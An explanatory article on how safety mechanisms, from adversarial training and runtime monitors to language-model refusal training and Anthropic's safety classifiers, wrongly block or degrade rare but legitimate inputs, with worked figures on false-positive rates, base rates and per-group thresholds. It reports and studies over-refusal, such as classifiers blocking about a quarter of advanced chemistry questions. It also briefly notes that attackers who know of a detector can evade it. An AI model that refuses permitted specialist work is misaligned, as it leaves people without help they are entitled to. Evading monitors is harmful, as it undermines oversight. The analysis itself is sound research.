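# How safety mechanisms degrade performance on rare but legitimate inputs

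## When does a safety mechanism fail on a legitimate input?

In machine learning, a safety mechanism is any component or training step that developers add to a system to prevent harm, even though it may reduce ordinary performance. Examples include a chatbot's filter and the software that brakes a car when its camera detects a pedestrian. These mechanisms do prevent harm, but each sometimes fails on a harmless input by blocking, overriding or corrupting something the unprotected system would have handled well. Such mistakes tend to occur on unusual inputs, so a mechanism can appear to barely reduce performance on ordinary data while a small group of people gets poor service.

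The base system is the model or controller without the safety mechanism. A legitimate input is one that a correct and fully informed overseer would want the system to handle normally. A false positive is a legitimate input that the mechanism treats as dangerous. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs, overall or within a named group, that are false positives.

### The main kinds of mechanism

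Robustness defences protect a model against adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that make the model misread it. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked examples paired with the right answers. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, warn that this method may reduce accuracy on clean images and widen the gaps between classes. For example, a phone app whose model was trained this way might misidentify an unaltered photo of a heron that the ordinary version identified correctly.

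A purifier, or denoiser, is a model that rewrites an input to remove a possible attack before the main model sees it. It can also remove fine detail. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put purifiers in front of an AI agent that answers questions about photos containing text. When the software first resized each photo to the purifier's working format, small text was lost. An agent could therefore give a wrong answer about a photo of a bus timetable.

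A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs or outputs during operation and rejects those it scores as unsafe. Many monitors look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data from which the model or mechanism learned. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) gradually brightened small photographs. Their network still recognised the cat in a badly overexposed photograph, but a good OOD monitor would have rejected the image.

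A shield blocks or replaces a controller's action when it cannot establish that the action is safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a version in which software uses a formal model of the surroundings to calculate beforehand how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state. If that risk is above a chosen limit, the shield replaces the action with a fallback such as braking. Automatic emergency braking in cars is a simpler mechanism of this kind, and it occasionally stops a car on an empty road.

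Language models usually have two layers of protection. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Its typical error is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, such as a gardener's question about how to kill a wasps' nest. The second layer is a safety classifier, a separate model that screens the language model's inputs or outputs. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the AI company Anthropic announced that patients' requests for help with their lab results would now trigger its classifier far less often, which suggests that the classifier had been flagging these legitimate requests.

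### The cost as a paired difference

To measure the damage, take one input x, run it through the base system, run it again with the mechanism in place, and subtract.

$$\text{cost}(x) = \text{performance}_{\text{base}}(x) - \text{performance}_{\text{protected}}(x)$$

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines a runtime monitor's availability cost as the useful performance a system loses because the monitor intervenes, averaged over a set of test inputs. Lin and colleagues calculate the loss from denoisers in the same way. One of their denoisers lowered the agent's accuracy on clean photographs by 4.0 percentage points at full resolution, and by 35.7 points when the software resized the photographs first.

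A system with a safety mechanism has to be compared with the same system without it. Comparing it with the best model on the market would include differences unrelated to safety. For this reason, *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of adversarially trained image classifiers, also compares the hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely similar architecture, and still finds a substantial loss of performance on clean images.

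The subtraction also means that a safety mechanism causes no loss on inputs the base system would have got wrong anyway. Suppose a correct answer that reaches the user scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If a car's monitor discards the base system's reading of a road sign, the loss is 1 − 0 = 1 when the reading was correct and 0 − 0 = 0 when it was wrong. Discarding a wrong reading may well make the car safer.

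Excluding inputs the classifier got wrong can make a large difference to the count of a monitor's harmful rejections. In one demonstration, Guerin and colleagues gave a small image classifier a deliberately strict monitor and altered the lighting of the test pictures. They report that the monitor rejected about 49 of every 100 images. The classifier was wrong on 18 of those, so rejecting them was helpful. It was right on the other 30 or so, which were close to half of all the images it classified correctly. Counting all 49 rejections as harmful would overstate the damage by more than half.

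A false positive is therefore different from a loss of performance. If a filter blocks a harmless question that the chatbot would have answered badly, that is a false positive, but performance is no worse. Adversarial training can make a model slightly worse at some pictures without producing any false positives, because the hardened model never flags anything.

How much a safety mechanism degrades performance also depends on how performance is measured. Guerin and colleagues ran a simulated car 53 times past a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, with smoke, glare and other disturbances in the camera image. A monitor stopped the car whenever the image looked faulty. The performance loss was 0.065 when scored image by image, but 0.8 when scored by how long the car kept moving, because a single false alarm ended the trip. The monitor prevented half the accidents in either case.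 I wouldn't call the image-by-image score exactly wrong, but it doesn't measure what matters to passengers.

Engineers can identify a safety monitor's needless interventions by replaying a simulated scenario with and without the monitor, as the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. Outside a simulator, the run without the monitor is often missing. When a chatbot's filter blocks a request, for example, there is no record of what the model would have done. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents biology tasks adapted from published research. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the company's filter blocked 40% of the tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Some of the blocked tasks might have ended in a refusal or a bad answer anyway, so 40% is an upper limit on the share that failed only because of the filter.

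### Three ways of being unusual

A rare input comes from a group that makes up a small share of the data or traffic on which developers built or tested the mechanism. An input can be rare, out-of-distribution or borderline without being either of the other two, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

*MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) uses the example of a program trained to find diseases in front-view chest X-rays. A front view of a patient with a disease that appears only a handful of times in the training set is rare but still within the training data, and it doesn't resemble an attack or misuse. A side view of a healthy chest is outside the training data, even in a hospital that takes side views every day. An input can also be common but close to the boundary with harmful ones, as when a school pupil asks a chatbot how a virus gets into a cell. Many textbooks answer this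 question and pupils ask it constantly, but its subject is close to the virology that a biology filter is meant to block.

Developers sometimes deliberately block probably harmless inputs near that boundary so that the mechanism misses fewer dangerous ones. This band of blocked inputs is called the safety margin.

Detectors also confuse these properties. Anudeep and Sundaresan explain that a model that has seen few examples of a disease separates it poorly from other diagnoses, so a detector meant to set aside foreign images also sets aside images of patients with that disease. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) names the same confusion as a main difficulty of the field. The practical reason to keep the properties apart is that they need different remedies. Training on more X-rays of the rare disease would help that patient, but more examples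 would not help the pupil, because the filter's developers have surely seen the pupil's question many times.

The phrase "outside the training data" is imprecise. It covers near misses, such as a side view of a chest, and distant ones, such as a holiday snapshot, and Guérin and colleagues point out that nobody can say at what brightness a photograph leaves the training distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) narrows the term for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It reserves the term for images that are unlike the training data but still within the conditions for which engineers designed the system. This restriction is useful here because an overseer would not want the system to handle a landing outside those conditions, so a monitor that rejects one has made no mistake.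 Out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs are a separate category, defined as the inputs on which the monitored model is wrong, whether or not they are unusual.

### What the damage looks like

When a system refuses a request, the user at least knows it and can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. Agents that work through a long task on their own are less able to do this, since, as Wintermute and colleagues note, a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail.

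When a monitor rejects an input, the system falls back on a default action, which may itself be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that looks for an emergency landing site. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. Rejecting a good landing site can therefore put people on the ground at greater risk, and the monitor sometimes reduces safety overall.

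When a safety mechanism replaces an action, the system does something nobody asked for. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), a file from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes complaints from some drivers of two Honda models that their cars braked hard with no apparent obstruction ahead. The file covers an estimated 295,000 cars. NHTSA reviewed 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash. These are complaints, and Honda replied that some customers may have misunderstood the system's limits. The reports also don't show that the cars would be safer without the system. In a November 2026 notice, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA's head credits the technology with preventing "countless crashes", and the agency asks for data on false-positive braking.

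A silently altered input is harder to catch. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) shows a clean photograph of food in which a purifier has visibly changed the kiwi, the bread and the strawberry. The main model receives only the altered photograph and returns an answer as usual, so a user who sees a wrong answer has no reason to suspect the purifier.

Finally, the user may get a weaker answer. Adversarial training can weaken the answer to any input. A fallback does so by design, because the system sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with biology questions to Claude Fable 5. How much weaker the answer is depends on the question. The fallback model may explain a blood test just as well but be of little use for designing a drug.

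### Legitimate for whom?

The fully informed overseer in the definition can easily judge the overexposed cat. Now suppose that a vaccine researcher asks a language model how to grow a pathogen. The request is harmless, since makers of live vaccines have to grow the organism they want to protect people from, as Anthropic points out. But someone planning an attack could type the same words. Knowledge and tasks that serve both harmful and beneficial ends are called dual use. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse biology requests, describes two common responses to them: refuse whole categories of biology, or allow broad access and accept some risk of misuse.

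Suppose a thousand people send the identical message, and one of them has bad intentions. A classifier that reads only the message has to treat them all alike. It can either block every message, producing 999 false positives, or let them all through and help the attacker. A better classifier that still reads only the message would have the same problem, because nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker from the other 999. The correct label depends on context that the mechanism may not have, such as who is asking, where they work, and who supervises them.

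A safety mechanism can fail because it reads a request carelessly or because it cannot verify who sent it. One task that Wintermute and colleagues wrote asks, in ordinary laboratory language, for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is a toxin. Another asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which is the sort of work that leads to antivenom, but the word "toxin" alone could set off a filter. A system that examined the file and the purpose of each task could do better on both, but it still could not tell a vaccine researcher from an impostor without some check on identity.

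Wintermute and colleagues decline to name a single correct refusal rate, and argue that a consumer chatbot open to everyone should not have to meet the same standard as a platform for verified scientists. They also do not claim that an ideal agent would never refuse the tasks in their harmless set. Publication shows that somebody once had a good reason to do the work, but it is little evidence about the next person who asks. A refusal rate on such tasks therefore measures how strict a system is, and it becomes an error rate only once someone has decided whom the system is supposed to serve.

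## Why can a low average error rate hide the damage?

Once a company has decided whom its filter should serve, it can calculate a single false-positive rate for everyone. That overall rate is an average in which each group counts in proportion to the number of requests it sends:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{overall}} = \sum_{g} w_g \cdot \text{FPR}_g$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of all legitimate requests, and $\text{FPR}_g$ is the false-positive rate within that group. A group with a small share adds little to the total, however high its $\text{FPR}_g$.

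Suppose a chatbot receives a million legitimate requests. Of these, 999,000 are ordinary, and the filter blocks 0.1% of them, or 999 requests. The other 1,000 come from specialists, such as research chemists, and the filter blocks 26% of those, or 260 requests. In total it blocks 1,259 requests, or about 0.126%, which is only 0.026 percentage points above the rate for ordinary requests. Even if the filter blocked every specialist request, the overall rate would be only about 0.2%.

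The same formula limits how much anyone can learn about one group from the average. No group can have more false positives than there are in total, so

$$\text{FPR}_g \le \frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{overall}}}{w_g}$$

With an overall error rate of 0.126%, a group that sends 1% of the requests can have an error rate of at most 12.6%. For a group that sends 0.1% of the requests, the same calculation gives 126%, so the average doesn't rule out an error on every request from that group. The average therefore limits a group's error rate only if the group's share of traffic is larger than the average.

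A team that wants to lower the average also has little reason to start with the specialists. In the example, halving the error rate for ordinary requests would cut the overall rate by about 40%, to 0.076%. Halving the specialists' error rate would cut the overall rate by only about 10%, even though the filter is 260 times as likely to block a specialist request as an ordinary one.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

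The 26% in the example is close to a measured figure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safety classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical weapons. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it.

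They then measured how often the classifiers blocked harmless material in several sets of requests. The broadest was a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's public chatbot. Another contained 1,000 everyday chemistry-related queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

The other two sets consist of exam questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 tasks. Students collected its questions from free online sources. Its chemistry portion has 203 high-school and 100 college questions, according to *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025). GPQA is harder, with graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are difficult to answer even with a search engine.

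| Requests | Share the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without the classifiers |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Everyday chemistry queries | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The classifiers blocked advanced chemistry questions about 17 times as often as school and college ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may not understand the subject well enough to judge complex technical material. The training lists may also have contributed, because most of the harmless chemistry on them concerns everyday life, industry or school, such as baking, cleaning products, batteries and high-school laboratory work. A classifier trained on many harmless examples like these, and few at graduate level, could easily treat technical difficulty as a sign of danger.

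GPQA questions only approximate what specialists ask. A working chemist is more likely to want help with a failed reaction than with a multiple-choice question, and the classifiers might block such requests more or less often. The researchers also did not publish what share of Claude.ai's traffic resembles GPQA. If it were one conversation in a thousand, their sample of 5,000 would contain about five, and the classifiers would block one or two of them. The sample was too small even to establish the overall increase of 0.38%, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant.

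An average does reveal when a filter is too strict with everyone. An earlier prototype of the classifiers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and the researchers called such rates impractical. They lowered the rate by listing many more harmless topics, adjusting the thresholds and varying the training examples more. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced false positives by finding topics that a classifier blocked too often and adding them to the harmless list. This works only if someone notices the topic, which is less likely when few people ask about it.

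Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on both sets of chemistry questions. They held robustness fixed across sizes, so a larger classifier could not score better by letting more attacks through. They conclude that the high GPQA rate mainly reflects the limited ability of current classifiers, and that better ones should lower it.

This is encouraging because it means at least some of the specialists' losses bring no added protection. However, the comparison held robustness at only 20%, which presumably means each classifier caught a fifth of the attacks. A filter in real use has to catch far more, and the improvement might be smaller at that level. Larger classifiers also cost more to run on every conversation, so a company has a reason to keep them small.

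### The successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that needs less compute and covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide. In December 2025, the system ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a filter records its decisions without enforcing them. The system flagged 0.05% of requests.

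Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original 0.38%. But the old and new rates come from different traffic and from filters that cover different topics. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, where it refused 0.073%. The drop from that rate is about 30%.

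They did not publish false-positive rates for GPQA, MMLU or any other specialist questions. They say only that the probe, tested separately, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did, and they give no figure. The larger classifier may correct many of those mistakes, but the probe's score still carries 55% of the weight in the final decision on exchanges the probe passes on. So it is unclear whether research chemists fared better or worse under the new system. An overall rate of 0.05% is compatible with either, because a group that sends fewer than one in 2,000 requests could have all of them blocked without pushing the overall rate above 0.05%.

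Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published between the two papers, does give a figure for one specialist field. After the company retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that training on more harmless examples of advanced biology would help. The retraining seems worthwhile if attacks are the main concern, but only the biology figure shows that it made the classifier worse for biologists.

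Even a fairly high average can understate the effect on a single field. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, although most biology and chemistry requests went to a weaker model.

### Why most alarms are false

Companies have good reason to keep the overall false-positive rate very low because harmful requests are rare. Suppose the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 10 in a million, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For every million requests, it raises 9 or 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, since it also blocks 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless requests.

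Fewer than 1% of the alarms in this example are therefore true. Statisticians call this share the precision, and it depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches (the true-positive rate, TPR) and the false-positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

This classifier is accurate despite its low precision, stopping 95% of harmful requests and allowing 99.9% of legitimate ones. But per million requests, catching the other 5% of harmful ones would add less than one true alarm, while halving the false-positive rate would spare about 500 legitimate requests.

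The effect is noticeable even when harm is much more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, gives an example in which only 44% of flagged queries would be malicious. It then scores monitors assuming that 8% of cases are harmful, and two of the models, Qwen3-8B-Instruct and Gemma3-27B, raised more false alarms than true ones.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for defences against deception, using 100,000 hypothetical interactions. When one interaction in a thousand is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99.9% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4%. For a given defence, precision varies more than tenfold with the base rate. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of detector quality, does not change, because its calculation leaves out the base rate.

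Base rates can also differ between groups, and this partly favours the filter. Suppose all 10 harmful requests in the million are technical questions that resemble the specialists' work, which is plausible for chemical weapons. Among the specialist-looking requests, the filter from the earlier example would then raise 260 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, so about one alarm in 28 would be true. All 999 of its alarms among ordinary requests would be false. The specialists would still be much worse off than anyone else, but the filter would catch harmful requests only in their group. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision separately wherever base rates differ, for instance by the kind of action someone requests.

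### Why a threshold does not carry over to a rare group

A safety classifier typically scores each request on how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold. To choose the threshold, developers run the classifier on a collection of harmless requests and pick a value that blocks no more than a set share of them.

Sharma and colleagues chose the classifier thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits on WildChat and OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on longer WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, and the rate on single WildChat queries could not exceed 5%. None of these limits applied to advanced chemistry, so blocking a quarter of the GPQA questions would not have counted against a threshold.

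Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. That limit permits ten refusals in 10,000 harmless chats. If ten of those chats came from research chemists, a classifier could refuse all ten and stay within the limit, provided it refused no others.

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn this kind of calibration into a guarantee. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, the error rate will on average stay below a level the developer chooses. But as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee covers the population as a whole. The method may make too many errors in one group and fewer than necessary in another, and still meet its overall target.

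*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) cites proofs that no calibration method can extend the guarantee to every possible group without assumptions about the data. Developers can get a guarantee for groups they name in advance by setting a separate threshold for each, but the results become erratic when a group has few calibration examples.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that, in predictions about Alzheimer's disease, a single threshold for everyone failed for groups whose prediction errors were more extreme than the population's, while separate thresholds for each group failed for groups that were too small. When a group had only one calibration example, its prediction ranges contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

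To guarantee an error rate of $\alpha$ for a group, a developer needs at least $\lceil 1/\alpha \rceil - 1$ examples from that group. That is 19 examples for an error rate of 5%, and 999 for the 0.1% in the filter example. If specialists send one legitimate request in a thousand, a developer who samples at random would have to go through about a million legitimate requests to find 999 from specialists. Collecting specialist questions on purpose is quicker, but then the guarantee holds only for requests like the ones collected, and exam questions may not be much like laboratory work.

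A separate threshold also reduces safety, because to block fewer chemists, the developer has to shrink the safety margin on technical chemistry, where an attacker's questions are likely to be. To help the chemists without missing more attacks, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling their questions from an attacker's.

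## What do adversarial training, smoothing and attack detectors cost on rare images?

Public image collections come with a correct label for every picture, so researchers can count a defence's mistakes in each class, which is much harder with a chatbot's traffic. Many researchers use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs divided equally into ten classes, including cats, ships and cars.

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a model misreads it. To make one, the attacker works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards a wrong answer, and changes all the pixels accordingly. The change to each pixel is commonly limited to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, which people barely notice. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested an undefended classifier that got 92.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, but none under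 PGD, a standard attack that repeats this adjustment many times.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the software makes small changes to a batch of training images to fool the current model, adjusts the model to classify the changed images correctly, then repeats the process on the adjusted model. The model gradually learns to rely on features that such changes cannot reverse.

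Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, were among the first to report how adversarial training affects individual classes. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial attacks.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
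| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary model misclassified every attacked image, so all four classes gained some protection. Cats gained the least and lost the most accuracy on clean images. The hardened model misclassifies an extra 235 of every thousand clean cat images, compared with 43 of every thousand clean car images. Cars fared no better in proportion, because their error rate also more than tripled, but I think the number of extra mistakes matters more to users than the ratio.

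Cats are hard to classify in CIFAR-10, even though the dataset has as many cats as ships. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary models also do worse on some classes than others, and that adversarial training tends to widen the gaps, including on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. Networks of very different designs struggled with the same classes, which suggests that the cause lies in the images. The researchers attribute the difficulty with cats to their resemblance to dogs.

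Xu and colleagues explain why adversarial training makes this worse. An attack can move any image a fixed distance towards another class, so training has to place the boundary as if the classes were closer together. They proved that for two bell-shaped clusters with different spreads, this moves the boundary towards the more spread-out cluster, which lowers that class's accuracy on clean images and raises the accuracy of the compact class.

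### When the class is also rare

A long-tailed dataset has a few common classes and many rare ones. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, analyse two classes that are equally spread out but unequal in number. In the simplest version, each image is a single number. The two classes follow bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at $-\eta$ and $+\eta$, and one class is $r$ times as common as the other. If the training guards against attacks of size $\epsilon$, the error rate for clean images of the rare class is

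$$\Phi\left(-\eta + \frac{\ln r}{2(\eta - \epsilon)}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below a given number. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training. The second term is the penalty for being rare, and it grows as $\epsilon$ approaches $\eta$.

When $\eta = 2$ and the classes are equally common, the error rate is 2.3% with either kind of training. If one class is 50 times as common as the other, the classifier mislabels 15% of the rare class after ordinary training and 48% after training against attacks of size 1. The error rate over all images rises only from about 0.4% to just under 1%, because the common class makes up 98% of the data and its error rate falls slightly.

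The pattern is similar on real images. Cho and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 50 times as many training images as the rarest. A model given standard adversarial training classified 52.7% of clean test images correctly overall, but only 12.7% in the rarest class. Under attack, its accuracy in that class was 1.0%. The experiment didn't include an ordinarily trained model, so we can't tell how much of this gap comes from having fewer training images. But in a separate experiment with weaker attacks, an ordinarily trained model withstood them better on the rarest classes than an adversarially trained one did.

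Much of this loss can be recovered. Cho and colleagues build a balanced training set by repeating rare images and dropping some common ones, and adversarially train a "teacher" model on it. They then train the final model on all the data, adjusting for class size and rewarding it for matching the teacher's outputs. Accuracy on clean images of the rarest class rose to 73.8%, slightly above the 70.8% for all classes. Earlier methods that adjust for class size had already reached between 63% and 70%, so the teacher mainly improved accuracy under attack.

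That success may be partly because the rarest class is trucks, and vehicles are among the easiest things in CIFAR-10 to recognise. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, is a harder test. When its largest class had 10 times as many images as its smallest, the method raised clean accuracy on the ten rarest classes from 20.4% to 38.9%, compared with 46.1% overall. Overall accuracy under attack also rose, from 17.3% to 22.4%, so the improvement didn't come from weaker protection. When the imbalance was 50 to 1, clean accuracy on the ten rarest classes was only 14.8%, compared with 38.1% overall.

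In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train with stronger attacks on rare classes and weaker attacks on common ones, which moves the boundary back towards the common classes. On CIFAR-100, adding this to the strongest existing method raised accuracy under attack in the rarer classes from 18.8% to 23.3%. They count the least common 80% of classes as rare, so this average could hide much worse results for the rarest classes.

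Rebalancing addresses a shortage of examples, so it would not do much for CIFAR-10's cats, which have as many training images as any other class. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a class's intrinsic difficulty also matters, but leave that problem to future work.

### Majority votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. This gives a mathematical guarantee, which adversarial training lacks. If the winning class has a share $p$ of the votes and the noise has standard deviation $s$, no change smaller than

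$$r = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The distance $r$ is called the certified radius. With 90% of the votes, it is 0.64 at $s = 0.5$ and 1.28 at $s = 1$, so developers who want a stronger guarantee have a reason to add more noise.

The trouble is that noise can carry an image out of its own class. Suppose again that each image is a single number, that one class occupies an interval of width 1, and that a second class occupies everything on either side. An image at the centre of the interval keeps a share

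$$2\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2s}\right) - 1$$

of the votes for its class. Images near the edge keep fewer, so the interval in which the class still wins becomes narrower.

| Noise $s$ | Share of votes at the centre | Width in which the class still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 68% | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 52% | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | just under 50% | 0 |

As the noise increases, the class loses little at first and then disappears abruptly. At $s = 0.75$, the smoothed classifier never returns it, even for a perfect example that the base system would always recognise. The same noise would hardly affect a class 10 units wide.

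Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this happens in any number of dimensions. If a class occupies a bounded region, enough noise always shrinks it. If the region is a ball of radius $R$, there are $c$ classes and each image has $d$ pixel values, the class is certain to vanish once

$$s > R\sqrt{\frac{c}{d}}$$

The threshold falls as $d$ grows because the noise in separate pixels adds up, moving a noisy copy further from the original. With two classes, a class region shaped like a ball of radius 1 vanishes at noise of about 0.65 in three dimensions and 0.14 in fifty. Regions that narrow to a point but extend to infinity, such as cones, can also shrink, but they never vanish.

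A small subgroup can also cause a smoothed classifier to misclassify most of a class, as Mohapatra and colleagues show with an artificial example on a line. Suppose that half of all the data belongs to class A and sits at 0, while 49% belongs to class B and sits close by on the left. B's remaining 1% lies far away on the right. If developers train the classifier with noise much larger than the gap between the two main clusters, the noisy copies of those clusters overlap almost completely. Class A then outweighs B there by 50 to 49, because B's distant 1% is too far away to count. The smoothed classifier therefore assigns B's whole main cluster to A and recognises, at most, the rare, distant subgroup. The example is extreme, because the proof requires a subgroup of this size to be more than 700 times as far from A as B's main cluster is.

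Mohapatra and colleagues also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, training each classifier with the same amount of noise that they later used for smoothing.

| Noise $s$ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean certified radius, correctly classified images | Mean certified radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
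| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |

For images that the smoothed classifier gets right, the guaranteed radius about triples from the first row to the last. The final column averages over all images, counting misclassified ones as having a radius of zero, and that average does not improve after $s = 0.50$. Doubling the noise from there halves the worst class's accuracy.

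Cats were again the worst class at both the lowest and the highest of these noise levels. These figures therefore describe hard classes, not rare ones. Performance on a rare class could well drop more if the model has learned only a small region for it, but testing that would require a long-tailed dataset.

Training with noise repairs much of the damage from smoothing. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed classifiers that had not seen noise in training, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes fell to 0% accuracy at $s = 0.50$, while one class reached 98%, because the classifier was giving nearly every image the same label. Training on 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 67% to 78% at $s = 0.12$, but only from 22% to 27% at $s = 1.00$, and with 50 copies at $s = 1.00$ it fell to 3%.

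Smoothing could use less noise for images near a boundary, where a narrow class is most at risk, and more elsewhere. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that this works in two dimensions, recovering some images from a very narrow class that ordinary smoothing had lost. They also proved that the noise level can vary only slightly between neighbouring images if the guarantee is to hold. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with 99.9% of the votes going to one class, the noise for a neighbouring image can be at most about 5% lower. For ImageNet's larger images, the limit is about 0.6%. On real images, their method reduced some of smoothing's problems, but they say it needs further improvement.

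### Rejecting suspected attacks

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects images that look like attacks. Yun and colleagues built one that examines how an image passes through the network's layers, because an attack often causes abrupt changes at a few of them. The detector gives each image a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of clean images would be wrongly rejected, much as developers of safety classifiers set theirs using harmless requests.

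At that setting, the detector stopped 99.3% of PGD attacks, all of which would have fooled the undefended classifier. The share of clean images that the system both accepted and classified correctly fell from 92.5% to 88.7%. This loss of 3.8 percentage points is smaller than the 5% of clean images rejected because the classifier would have misread some of those images anyway. Raising the false-positive rate to 10% increased the share of attacks stopped to only 99.7% and lowered clean accuracy by another 4 points.

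These attackers did not know about the detector. When attackers knew about it and designed their changes to avoid it, the system withstood only 21% to 23% of attacks at the 5% setting. Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised this to about 93%, but it also brings back the drawbacks of adversarial training.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can lower overall accuracy. Yun and colleagues' undefended classifier still got about 26% of images right under a simpler, one-step attack. If 1% of images were attacked this way, its overall accuracy would be 91.8%, and adding the detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would lower that to 91.6%. If 5% were attacked, the same detector would raise overall accuracy from 89.2% to 90.8%. This calculation treats a needless rejection and a successful attack as equally bad, so where a successful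 attack could cause an accident, a detector may be worthwhile even if only 1% of images are attacked.

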